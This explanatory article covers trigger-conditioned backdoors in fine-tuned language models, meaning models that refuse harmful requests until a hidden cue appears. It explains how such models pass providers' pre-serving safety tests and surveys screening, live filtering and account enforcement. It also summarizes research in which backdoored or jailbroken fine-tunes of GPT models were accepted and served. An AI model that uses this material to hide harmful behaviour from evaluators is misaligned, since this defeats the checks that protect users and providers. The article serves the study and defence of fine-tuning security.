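# Fine-tuned language models that behave safely until a hidden trigger appears

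## What a trigger-conditioned fine-tune is

A trigger-conditioned fine-tune is a language model that someone has trained further so that it refuses harmful requests in ordinary use but complies with them when a particular cue appears in the prompt. Security researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor and the cue its trigger. The problem mostly concerns companies, called providers, that fine-tune models on customers' examples and run the customized copies on their own servers. The provider can test a customized model for safety before the customer gets to use it, which is called pre-serving evaluation. If the test prompts lack the trigger, a backdoored model answers them much as a safe model would.

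### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. The first and largest stage of training sets the weights so that the model predicts the next piece of text well. The resulting "base" model has only a weak tendency to refuse requests. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested three base models on 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests, some asked directly and others disguised. Another model judged the answers, and rated 65.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's as harmful, 72.1% of Gemma-2-9B's and 33.3% of Qwen3-8B's.

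Refusal comes from a later stage. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning: developers collect prompts $x$ with the answers $y$ they would like to see, and adjust the weights $\theta$ to make those answers more probable. In symbols, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to each successive piece of the answer. If some of the prompts are harmful and their target answers are refusals, the model learns to refuse, and it carries this over to harmful requests that it never saw in training. It doesn't take many. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the examples and the model then responded safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

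Other methods lower the harmful share further. When Nguyen and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning to Llama-3.1-8B, the harmful share fell from 65.5% to 34.3%. With preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, it fell to 1.2%. But the same model refused 34.4% of a set of harmless prompts worded to look dangerous, up from 6.0%.

Commercial developers combine training stages. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI starts with supervised examples and continues with reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model's good answers. For GPT-5 the reward was the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so an unsafe answer received no reward however useful it was. A model trained this way will sometimes give a general, harmless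 answer where an older one would have refused outright. A safety test therefore has to count harmful answers, because counting answers without a refusal would be misleading.

With all of these methods, the tendency to refuse comes from the same weights as everything else the model does, not from a separate rule, so further training can change it.

### What fine-tuning changes, and what the customer controls

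A customer's fine-tuning job is more training of the same kind, on a much smaller set of examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the existing weights:

$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\big(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\, \theta + \Delta\theta\big).$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer the customer wants in example $i$, $u_i$ is the user's message and $s_i$ is the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The vertical bar matters most for backdoors, because training raises the probability of an answer *given everything in the input*, and nothing in the formula requires the model to treat two similar inputs alike. If the wanted answers depend on some feature of the input, the best-fitting change to the weights makes the model respond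 to that feature. Honest customers routinely rely on this, for example to get a formal tone for complaints and a relaxed one for small talk.

Fine-tuning a model on a hosted service takes little work from the customer. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists four steps: building a dataset, uploading it, creating the training job and evaluating the result. The dataset needs at least 10 examples, and the guide recommends starting with 50. According to OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the customer must specify a base model and a training file. The customer may also choose the training method, the number of passes through the data (1 to 50), the number of examples per training step (1 to 256) and a multiplier for the size of each adjustment, or leave these on automatic. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists nearly the same options, with a seed for reproducibility and a suffix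 for the model's name.

When a customer fine-tunes a closed model, the provider runs the training with its own code. According to Qi and colleagues, the provider keeps the new weights and gives the customer an address to send prompts to. The customer can't edit the weights or change the training procedure, but can still create a backdoor, which only requires writing the training examples and the later prompts.

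OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access on May 7, 2026, and remaining customers won't be able to create new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will stay available until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft still offers fine-tuning of both OpenAI's models and open ones such as Llama-3.3-70B. In February 2026, it extended training on two older OpenAI models for current customers, according to the company blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026).

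### The backdoor as a conditional rule

Let $M$ be the customized model, $x$ a harmful request, $t$ the trigger, and $x+t$ the same request with the trigger in it. The backdoor is then a rule with two branches:

- $M(x)$ is a refusal, or some other safe answer;
- $M(x+t)$ is the harmful answer.

The model behaves as usual on harmless requests. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), defines a trigger backdoor similarly: the model produces the attacker's chosen behaviour only if the input meets certain conditions, and behaves normally otherwise. The survey adds that a trigger is no longer limited to a single secret word. Researchers have built backdoors that respond to long text templates, to a topic, or to the language of the request, so a check that looks for odd strings may miss them.

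*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a harmless example, a small model that correctly answers questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" even when the user suggests Quito. When a certain short phrase comes before the question, the model agrees with the user's wrong suggestion. Someone who tested it on thousands of ordinary questions would see correct answers and could find the phrase only by guessing it.

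The safety version differs in that it removes a behaviour, refusal, while the trigger is present. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that this kind of backdoor adds no specific new output. The information in the harmful answer may well have been in the model from the start, and the fine-tune only makes refusal depend on one more condition.

### Two rates, of which the provider sees one

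Two numbers describe a model like this. Take $N$ harmful test requests $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and let $J$ be a judge, human or automated, that returns 1 if an answer complies with the harmful request and 0 if it doesn't. The untriggered harmful rate is

$$R_{0} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(M(x_i)\big),$$

and the triggered harmful rate is

$$R_{t} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(M(x_i+t)\big).$$

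Suppose a provider tests each customized model on the same 100 harmful requests and serves the model only if it complies with at most 10 of them.

| Model | Harmful answers without the trigger | Harmful answers with the trigger | Provider's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 2 | 2 | serve |
| Fine-tune that is harmful on every prompt | 90 | 90 | block |
| Fine-tune with a backdoor | 3 | 85 | serve |

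The provider's test gives only the first column of numbers, where the backdoored model differs from the original by a single answer, which is well within chance. To get the next column, the provider would have to write $x_i+t$, and it doesn't know $t$. More test requests of the same kind would estimate the 3% more precisely but wouldn't measure the 85%.

The top row shows that the trigger does not change the original model's behavior, so a researcher can tell that the effect comes from the fine-tuning, not from the trigger alone.

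The papers mostly use the term "attack success rate", but not always with the same meaning. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, it is the share of *triggered* prompts on which the model misbehaves. Nguyen and colleagues use it for the share of harmful prompts that get past a model with no backdoor.

### Three things it resembles

**Some fine-tuned models are harmful without a trigger.** Li and colleagues call this safety alignment drift and distinguish it from backdoors, which a particular input must activate. An attacker can cause drift on purpose. Qi and colleagues raised the share of clearly harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 91.8% on their set of 330 harmful requests. Drift can also happen by accident, as when the same model reached 31.8% after training on Alpaca, a common general-purpose dataset not designed to do harm. An ordinary safety test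 has a good chance of catching drift because the rate of harmful answers rises even without a trigger. Li and colleagues note that drift and backdoors can occur together. If a clumsy backdoor also weakens refusals in general, a tester can detect that weakening without knowing the trigger.

A **jailbreak prompt** is a wording that gets an unmodified model to answer what its developers trained it to refuse. Yuan and colleagues show a mild instance: OpenAI's o3 refused a question when its wording suggested bad intent but answered a neutrally phrased request for the same information. The weakness is in the provider's own model, so anyone can exploit it, and the provider can reproduce it, test for it and train against it. A trigger, by contrast, can be an arbitrary cue that has no special effect on any other model, so a provider could run every known jailbreak prompt against a customized model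 without finding the trigger.

**Poisoning by a third party.** An outsider corrupts the training data, or supplies an already corrupted model, and the model's owner is the victim. Research on backdoors began with this case. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained image classifiers that did well on normal pictures but classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a certain sticker on it. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, planted a backdoor in a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, with a success rate of about 95%. In 2023 Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial chat model, to illustrate how a harmful model could pass a safety audit. Its rate of harmful responses was 4.2% without the trigger and 63.3% with it.

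### Who knows what

Gu and colleagues describe a user who sends out a network for training, gets it back, and measures its accuracy on held-out examples. The user rejects the network if its accuracy is below a set target. The attacker's first goal is therefore for the network to do well on examples the attacker has never seen, and the second is for it to misbehave when the trigger appears.

The hosted service keeps this structure but reverses the roles. The customer, who pays for the training and will use the model afterwards, plants the backdoor and knows the trigger. The provider, who trains the model and owns the machines, runs the test without knowing the trigger. In the simple case, the trigger is somewhere in the file the customer uploaded, but nothing marks it as a trigger. The provider also has the weights from before and after the job and can see the prompts that arrive later. The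 user Gu and colleagues describe had the returned network and a reserve of test examples, but couldn't see the training data. So the provider starts with far more information, even if a test with plain harmful prompts uses none of it.

A model that complies with every request would be simpler to make and use than one that complies only when a trigger is present, but the provider may refuse to serve it. According to OpenAI's guide, the company blocks a customized model from deployment if too many of its answers fail in any one safety category. A trigger-conditioned model passes this check because it refuses harmful requests when the trigger is absent. The provider will see the same refusals if it tests the model again later, perhaps after a complaint.

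A trigger is inconvenient for the customer, who has to include it in every harmful request and send those requests through the provider's servers. Someone with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can train the refusals away privately, where nobody tests the model, and has no reason to hide the result if it is for their own use. Hiding harmful behavior behind a trigger is therefore worth the effort only if the hosted model can do something harmful that open-weight models can't do or do noticeably worse.

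## What hosted services check before and after serving a customized model

A hosted service has four chances to stop a backdoored model. It can screen the training file before the job starts, test the finished model, filter requests and answers while the customer uses it, and suspend the customer's account. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google publish documents that cover some of these stages. The documents are guides for customers, and the companies may well run checks they don't disclose, so a company may cover a stage that its documents leave out.

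### Screening the training file

According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the service checks the uploaded data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If any of this content exceeds a set severity level, the job fails before training starts. The customer gets a message naming the categories and isn't charged. Microsoft introduced this screening in May 2024, when it opened GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public. According to a post on the company's blog, *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements* (AliciaFrame, 2024), Microsoft was worried about customers who remove a model's safety training by accident and "bad actors" who do it deliberately.

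OpenAI also screens training files. One customer posted its rejection message in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. According to the message, the file either contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies or tries to create model outputs that violate them. "Too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates a few. The second reason is closer to the check a provider needs to catch backdoors, because it concerns what the examples would teach the model, but the message doesn't explain how OpenAI judges this.

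On Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division AWS that offers models from several developers, the rules can come from the base model's developer. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error for jobs in which automated tests find material that may conflict with the license terms of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AWS advises customers who get this error to check their training data against Anthropic's usage policies.

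A content screen can catch plainly harmful answers in a training file whatever trigger accompanies them. But a backdoor is a relation between examples, which isn't suspicious in itself because honest customers' files contain such relations too. A screen that checks examples one at a time has nothing to flag if none looks harmful, which is one reason researchers have built auditing agents that read the file as a whole.

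### Testing the finished model

OpenAI tests each customized model in 13 categories of harm, including threats, hate, instructions for self-harm, sexual content involving minors, advice on illegal acts and the disclosure of sensitive data. Each category has its own pass threshold.

Separate thresholds for each category are stricter than the same threshold applied to the average. Suppose a provider used 20 test requests in each of 13 categories, and a model gave harmful answers to all 20 in one category and to none in the others. Its overall harmful rate would be 20 out of 260, or 7.7%, so it would pass a 10% limit on the average but fail a 10% limit on each category.

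After training, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model and scores the answers in the same four categories it uses for the training data. It then gives a single verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable". Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have set up their own content filters for later use. The service records only the verdict, so if someone reports a model months later, no one can tell from the logs how close it came to failing.

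The page describing this test names GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Microsoft's current fine-tuning guide also covers newer models and indicates that safety tests are still part of the process. Microsoft says that when a customer pauses a job, the service creates a deployable checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, only after safety evaluations are complete. OpenAI and Microsoft both let customers use the last three versions of the model that a job produces. These have different weights and may behave differently, so a provider has to test each one.

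Both of Microsoft's descriptions are about OpenAI's models. Microsoft also fine-tunes open models, but testing those before serving gives less protection because attackers can train them privately.

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an evaluation that customers can choose to run after training. The customer chooses what it measures, and Google's example is fluency. Google Cloud's overview of tuning lists this evaluation and the measurements from training as the ways to evaluate a tuned model. Both measure how well the model does its task, and neither is a safety test that the model must pass.

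Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft publishes the number of test prompts or the thresholds, so an outsider can't calculate how likely a model with a given rate of harmful responses is to pass. The companies have a reason to keep the thresholds private, since an attacker who knew them would know how much harmful behavior a model can show and still pass. The number of prompts is less sensitive, and publishing it would let readers judge how precise the result is.

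For detecting backdoors, it matters whether the customer's data influences the test. Microsoft writes that it uses the same approach as for its base models, which suggests that it runs a standard set of simulated conversations regardless of what the customer has uploaded. OpenAI doesn't say whether its tests depend on the customer's data. A standard set makes results comparable between customers, but researchers have demonstrated on commercial services that a backdoored model can pass it. The alternative, attack-specific elicitation, is to test the model with the cue or format that its training data suggests could be the trigger.

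There is a case for using customers' data in the safety test even when the customers are honest. Microsoft tells customers to give a fine-tuned chat model the same system message it had in training, because the model might not perform as expected with a different one. The effects of fine-tuning are therefore most likely to appear with that message, and a safety test that omits it may also miss harmful behavior that the customer caused by accident.

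### When harmless models fail

Stricter tests would block more harmless models, and customers already complain when this happens. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that a customized version of GPT-4.1 mini failed OpenAI's safety tests. The training examples paired questions about analyzing data with lists of steps. The customer then retrained on an older dataset whose model had passed, using the same settings and random seed, and this time the model failed.

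The data and settings had not changed, so the most likely explanation is that the test had. A reply in the thread supports this. According to the reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem, and the customer might have to wait a day or two before retrying the rejected job.

The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* reports that OpenAI's screening rejected a file for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their smaller versions but accepted it for GPT-3.5. The customer had run every example through OpenAI's public moderation model with a very low threshold, and it flagged nothing. If the account is accurate, OpenAI's screening uses something besides that moderation model and is stricter for newer base models. Another user in the thread complained of spending time and money on a dataset that was blocked a month later.

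Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether these datasets were harmless, and two forum threads are too few to show how often this happens. But even a low false positive rate, the share of harmless customized models that a check wrongly flags, could block far more harmless models than backdoored ones. Suppose a provider trains 10,000 harmless models and 10 backdoored ones in a month. A test that caught every backdoor with a false positive rate of 1% would also block 100 harmless models, so only about one in eleven blocked models would be backdoored. Someone would have to review all 110, or the provider would turn away honest customers along with attackers.

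To make up for false alarms, OpenAI and Microsoft tell customers which categories a model failed, and Microsoft doesn't charge for a training run whose model it blocks. This is fair to honest customers, who can correct their data and try again, but it gives attackers the same information and free attempts. A provider could reduce that advantage by counting each customer's failures and sending repeated ones to a human reviewer, though this would delay honest customers who fail repeatedly.

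### OpenAI's retreat from fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, on a schedule that overlaps with the retirement of older base models and of Evals, its tool for customers to test models themselves.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job can no longer start one |
| July 2, 2026 | The same applies to organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days |
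| October 23, 2026 | OpenAI shuts down customized versions of several older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano |
| November 30, 2026 | OpenAI shuts down Evals |
| January 6, 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer create fine-tuning jobs |

Existing customized models last as long as their base models. As of August 2026, OpenAI had announced no retirement date for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini. It normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, though it can give less for safety or legal reasons. Customized versions of these two models will therefore probably run until at least February 2027.

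If a model already in service has a backdoor, it has passed its test and would pass it again. Closing the service to new fine-tuning jobs limits how many more backdoored models customers can add, but it doesn't affect the ones already running. For these, the provider has to rely on checks during use.

### Filtering live answers

A live filter is a separate program, usually a classifier, that checks requests before they reach the model or answers before they are returned. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes such filters as a barrier against harmful output that doesn't directly influence the model's behavior. This separation helps against a malicious customer, whose training examples change the model's weights but not the filter.

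The provider can also filter the model's output without knowing the trigger $t$, or even that one exists. To get harmful text out of the model, the customer has to send $x+t$, the harmful request with the trigger in it. The model produces the harmful answer $M(x+t)$ on the provider's servers, so the provider can examine it before it reaches the customer.

If the filter catches a share $d$ of these answers, the share of triggered requests that still ends in a delivered harmful answer is

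$$R_t\,(1-d).$$

The backdoored model from the earlier example gave harmful answers to 85 of 100 triggered requests. If the filter caught 90% of those answers, an average of 8.5 per 100 triggered requests would still get through. The pre-serving evaluation would not have helped, because the model had passed it.

Filtering requests protects less than filtering answers, because a request may look harmless or have an unclear purpose while the answer contains the harmful information. But a request filter can act before the model has written anything. Chat services usually show an answer as the model writes it, so a filter that waits for the whole answer acts too late unless the provider holds the text back. OpenAI does this with GPT-5 for users it suspects of violating its policies. It delays the answer while it runs additional checks, and if the answer fails them, the user receives no text.

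OpenAI wrote that description for GPT-5, which isn't listed in its supervised fine-tuning guide, so it doesn't establish that customized copies of GPT-4.1 get the same treatment. Microsoft's documentation covers more models, describing default filters on all the models it offers except audio ones. These filters cover the four categories from the pre-serving evaluation, plus copyrighted ("protected") material and prompts that try to override the model's instructions.

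Amazon's classifiers may do more to monitor use than to block harmful answers. AWS may run them on the use of any Bedrock model, including models that customers have fine-tuned there, and it uses the results to identify potential violations and recurring behavior. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* has almost the same wording for customized versions of Amazon's own Nova models hosted on SageMaker, another AWS service. This monitoring can reveal that an account regularly produces harmful answers, but it wouldn't keep those answers from the customer unless something else blocked them.

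A filter's usefulness also depends on who controls its settings. Microsoft lets customers configure filtering separately for each model they deploy, and Google lets them set the thresholds of its configurable filters. That helps a publisher of crime fiction, whose ordinary text might trip a strict violence filter. But a customer who is an attacker can relax the same filters, so against a backdoor the provider can count only on safeguards that the customer can't change. AWS customers can adjust Nova's safeguards to their business requirements, in areas that include malware, but can't switch off certain essential ones, such as those that protect children and privacy.

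The value of $d$ is uncertain as well. Classifiers make mistakes, and they look only for the kinds of harm their designers chose. Microsoft's categories, for example, include none specifically for advice on fraud. The customer has also shaped how the model answers, so a filter may not work as well on a customized model as it did on ordinary harmful text. Every filter also blocks some harmless answers, which pushes providers to make it less strict.

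### Acting against accounts

An attacker has to pass the evaluation before serving only once, but every harmful answer has to get past the live filter. If the filter caught each harmful answer with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, five such answers would all get through only once in 100,000 attempts. Real mistakes aren't independent, since a filter that misses one answer tends to miss similar ones. Still, a customer who uses a backdoor regularly can be caught on many more occasions than a test before serving provides, and a provider that counts flagged answers per account can act on the pattern.

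OpenAI describes such a procedure for GPT-5. It sorts requests by risk, and if an organization's requests repeatedly reach the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organization loses access to the model. OpenAI also recommends that companies whose applications have many users attach an identifier to each user, so that it can block one person without blocking the rest. It may currently restrict or block individual users for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. The identifiers don't help against a customer who planted the backdoor, because the customer assigns them, so OpenAI would have to act against the whole organization.

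A provider's options after a warning depend on what data it has kept. Google Cloud may log a customer's prompts if its classifiers detect suspicious activity, but only to investigate a possible violation of its policies. According to AWS's *Responsible use*, a page about the first generation of Nova models, Bedrock doesn't store or review customers' prompts or the model's answers. But according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company may store or review them in limited circumstances, under rules that vary by model.

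A flagged prompt from a backdoored model probably contains the trigger. A provider that has kept the prompt can put its standard harmful requests into the same surrounding text and rerun the safety test. If the model now complies with requests it used to refuse, the provider has roughly measured how often the model gives harmful answers when triggered, and can withdraw the model as well as suspend the account. A provider that keeps only a count of flagged answers knows which account to question but doesn't have the text it needs to run this test. Stronger privacy protections for customers therefore make backdoors harder to investigate.

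All of this assumes that the model stays on the provider's servers. Customers can download the weights of some models after fine-tuning. Once a customer runs a copy on other machines, the answers no longer pass through the provider's filter, and suspending the account doesn't stop the model. For these models, the provider can act only before it hands over the weights, by checking the training data and the finished model.

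## Demonstrations on commercial fine-tuning services

Qi and colleagues published their backdoor experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo in October 2023, about two months after OpenAI opened that model to fine-tuning. OpenAI has since changed its checks and is retiring the model, but later researchers have reused the experiment's test requests and scoring method.

### The 2023 experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo

To measure harm, Qi and colleagues built a benchmark of 330 test requests from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, with 30 requests for each of 11 categories of forbidden use. The categories include malware, child abuse content and physical harm, but also political campaigning and tailored financial advice. OpenAI's policy also restricted legal advice, medical diagnosis and high-risk government decisions. Qi and colleagues left these out because the unmodified models already mostly complied with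 such requests, which made them unsuitable for testing whether fine-tuning removes refusals.

The harmful rate counts every request equally, so writing campaign material raises it as much as writing malware does. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the rate ignores how serious each harm is.

GPT-4 scored each answer using the company's policy, the request and a scoring guide. It had to explain its reasoning before giving a score from 1, for a refusal, to 5, for an answer that fully carried out the request. The harmful rate is the share of answers that scored 5, so an answer with prohibited content that didn't quite do what the user wanted could score 4 and not count.

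Searching the answers for refusal phrases would have been cheaper but less accurate. When asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, the model wrote an article that reviewed the evidence and found no link. The phrase search found no refusal phrases and counted the answer as harmful, while GPT-4 gave it a 1.

| Measure | Original model | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, with trigger |
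|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that GPT-4 scored 5 | 1.8% | 4.2% | 63.3% |
| Average score (1 to 5) | 1.13 | 1.21 | 3.84 |
| Answers flagged by OpenAI's public moderation tool | 0% | 0% | 7.3% |

The original model gave harmful answers to 6 of 330 requests. The backdoored model gave 14 harmful answers without the trigger and 209 (63.3%) with it. Hiding the behavior made the attack less effective, since an openly harmful fine-tune of the same model reached 91.8%. The comparison doesn't include the original model with the trigger added, though an arbitrary cue is unlikely to have made that model comply.

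The moderation tool flagged 24 of the 330 triggered answers (bottom row of the table). Even if all 24 were among the 209 harmful answers that GPT-4 scored 5, the tool caught only about 11% of those. It mainly looked for toxic and explicit language, which calmly worded instructions for fraud don't contain. A provider that filtered live answers with this tool alone in 2023 would have delivered most of the backdoor's output. Current filters may do much better.

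### Accepted, served, and clean in the researchers' own test

A study like this can make three separate claims: that the provider accepted the training job, that it served the finished model, and that the model behaved safely when the researchers tested it without the trigger. Only the first two are evidence about the provider's checks. The third describes the model and suggests what a provider would find with a similar test, but the researchers chose the requests, the judge and the standard for passing.

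OpenAI trained and served the backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Qi and colleagues found gave harmful answers to 4.2% of requests without the trigger. However, OpenAI also accepted a file of openly harmful examples and served the resulting model, which gave harmful answers to 91.8% of such requests. Any reasonable safety test would have caught that second model, so OpenAI either ran no such test on customized models or didn't act on the result. The backdoored model therefore didn't have to pass a safety test to be served. Qi and colleagues present the backdoor as an illustration of how an audit could fail, and their evidence supports that.

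OpenAI screened training data at the time, but as far as Qi and colleagues know, none of their fine-tuning jobs set off this screening or any other safety measure. They also ran 100 openly harmful training examples through several tools. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 21% of the answers, and the fine-tuning service's own screening flagged none. GPT-4, using the same scoring guide as in the benchmark, gave all 100 examples the highest harm score. OpenAI could have built a much stricter screen with a model it already had, though at the risk of rejecting more files from honest customers.

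Qi and colleagues tested another defense, mixing safety examples into the customer's data. For the model fine-tuned on openly harmful data, this cut the harmful rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. They warn against relying on it alone when the customer may have planted a backdoor. A model can learn to refuse from the added examples and still comply when the trigger is present.

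They told OpenAI about their results before publishing, and cautioned that OpenAI might add protections that would keep others from reproducing them.

Researchers could run a stronger test of a provider's evaluation by submitting an openly harmful job and a trigger-conditioned one to the same service at about the same time. If the provider blocked the openly harmful model and served the backdoored one, the trigger would be the likely reason. If it served both, as OpenAI did in 2023, researchers would learn little about the trigger's effect.

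### Data poisoning in OpenAI's later models

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, came closer to such a comparison. Their study, published at the AI conference AAAI, is about data poisoning, in which a small share of bad examples in a training set changes how the model behaves. They considered three threat models, meaning accounts of who causes the harm and how:

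- **Malicious fine-tuning:** a customer wants to remove a model's safeguards. The test was whether the model complied with harmful requests.
- **Imperfect curation:** nobody intends harm, but a company trains on a collection of texts that happens to be one-sided. The test was whether the model became biased against Joe Biden.
- **Intentional contamination:** an outsider publishes poisoned material in the hope that a developer will collect it for training. The test was whether the model wrote code with a security hole when a certain cue was in the prompt, and secure code otherwise.

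Only the contamination test has a trigger. The attacker in that scenario is an outsider, but a customer could plant the same behavior through a fine-tuning service.

Bowen and colleagues ran all three tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the data meant to remove safeguards, then detected the harmful behavior and disabled the finished models. It left the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 available, and these gave moderately harmful answers. Bowen and colleagues infer that OpenAI didn't evaluate fine-tuned versions of the two older models. At the time of these experiments, OpenAI was therefore checking at least some models after training, and the check caught openly harmful ones.

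The check was less consistent on political bias. OpenAI blocked the biased version of GPT-4o mini but served a version of GPT-4o with nearly the highest possible bias score.

Most of the GPT models didn't learn the trigger-dependent behavior. GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree at the largest share of poisoned examples that Bowen and colleagues tried, and OpenAI served the backdoored model even though a post-training check was in place. The trigger may not be why the model passed, because insecure code doesn't fit well under the harm categories that OpenAI lists for the check. A model that always wrote insecure code might also have passed, but Bowen and colleagues didn't submit one for comparison. They also don't report a separate score for the model without its trigger, so the study doesn't show how well the behavior was hidden.

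In a further experiment, Bowen and colleagues changed the safeguard-removal data, and this time OpenAI accepted the GPT-4o job and served the model. It refused 4% of harmful requests phrased in the training wording, compared with 94% for the original GPT-4o. This is better evidence about OpenAI's checks than the insecure-code result, because OpenAI had blocked a GPT-4o model trained on a plainer version of the data. Bowen and colleagues give no refusal rate for plainly worded requests, so here too they haven't shown that the model behaves safely without the cue.

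### Whether larger models are easier to poison

OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so Bowen and colleagues turned to open ones to find out whether size matters. They fine-tuned 24 models from eight series, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, or individual weights. Each model received a score from 0 to 1 on each test, before and after training, and the difference is how much bad behavior it learned. They then fitted a line of the form

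$$V = \alpha_s + \gamma_r + \beta \log N,$$

where $V$ is the learned score, $N$ is the number of parameters, $\alpha_s$ allows each model series its own starting level and $\gamma_r$ does the same for each share of poisoned data. A positive $\beta$ means that larger models learn more of the bad behavior from the same data.

The table shows results after five passes through the data. The middle column converts $\beta$ into the expected rise in score for a model ten times larger, assuming the logarithm is natural. The p-value is the probability of a trend at least this strong if model size had no effect.

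| Test | $\beta$ | Rise in score for a tenfold larger model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code when the cue is present | 0.024 | 0.06 | 0.129 |

Larger models lost their safeguards and picked up bias more readily than smaller ones. They also seemed to learn the trigger-dependent behavior more readily, but this trend was weaker and could be due to chance. Bowen and colleagues call the evidence for it "inconclusive but suggestive".

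One series, Google's Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend, with larger models learning less. Without it, the trend for insecure code also becomes statistically significant. This is weak evidence, because excluding a series after seeing that it goes against a trend will make almost any trend look stronger. It also isn't clear that Gemma 2 is an exception on the insecure-code test. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that its larger models are less susceptible at about 64% on that test, compared with 96% on the test of complying with harmful requests.

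The training method may also matter. Bowen and colleagues used a memory-saving method that adjusts a small set of added weights. Li and colleagues found in their survey that, in tests of AI agents trained with ordinary full fine-tuning, larger models tended to show the backdoor behavior even without the trigger, which would make the backdoor easier to catch.

### Two attack studies from 2025

*Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (Li, Wang and Li, 2025) reports that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to more than 97% of triggered requests on one test set and about 96% on another. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic complied with nearly any harmful request after being fine-tuned through commercial services.

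The table separates the three claims for each experiment.

| Experiment | Job accepted | Model served | Researchers' own test without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | Yes | 4.2% harmful |
| Bowen and colleagues, safeguard removal, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Yes | No, disabled after training | Not applicable (no trigger) |
| Bowen and colleagues, insecure code, GPT-4o mini | Yes | Yes | No separate score |
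| Li, Wang and Li, four OpenAI models | Yes | Yes | 1.4% to 2.3% harmful |
| Murphy and colleagues, OpenAI models and Claude 3 Haiku | Yes | Yes | Not among the comparisons |
| Murphy and colleagues, Google models | Yes, with no moderation in place | Yes | Not among the comparisons |

Murphy and colleagues mainly studied how harmful a fine-tuned model can become, not how well it hides that harmfulness. Their results for Google's models don't show whether a moderation check can be evaded, because Google's Vertex AI platform didn't moderate fine-tuning jobs. They fine-tuned Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's Bedrock, which did moderate them. Their team overlaps with that of Bowen and colleagues, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

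The results of Li, Wang and Li are the strongest evidence that a trigger can get a harmful model past a commercial provider's evaluation. OpenAI served triggered versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the same two base models whose openly harmful versions it had disabled in the earlier experiments. Together, the two studies approximate the matched pair of jobs described above, but the researchers, training data and dates differ, and OpenAI may have changed its evaluation in between.

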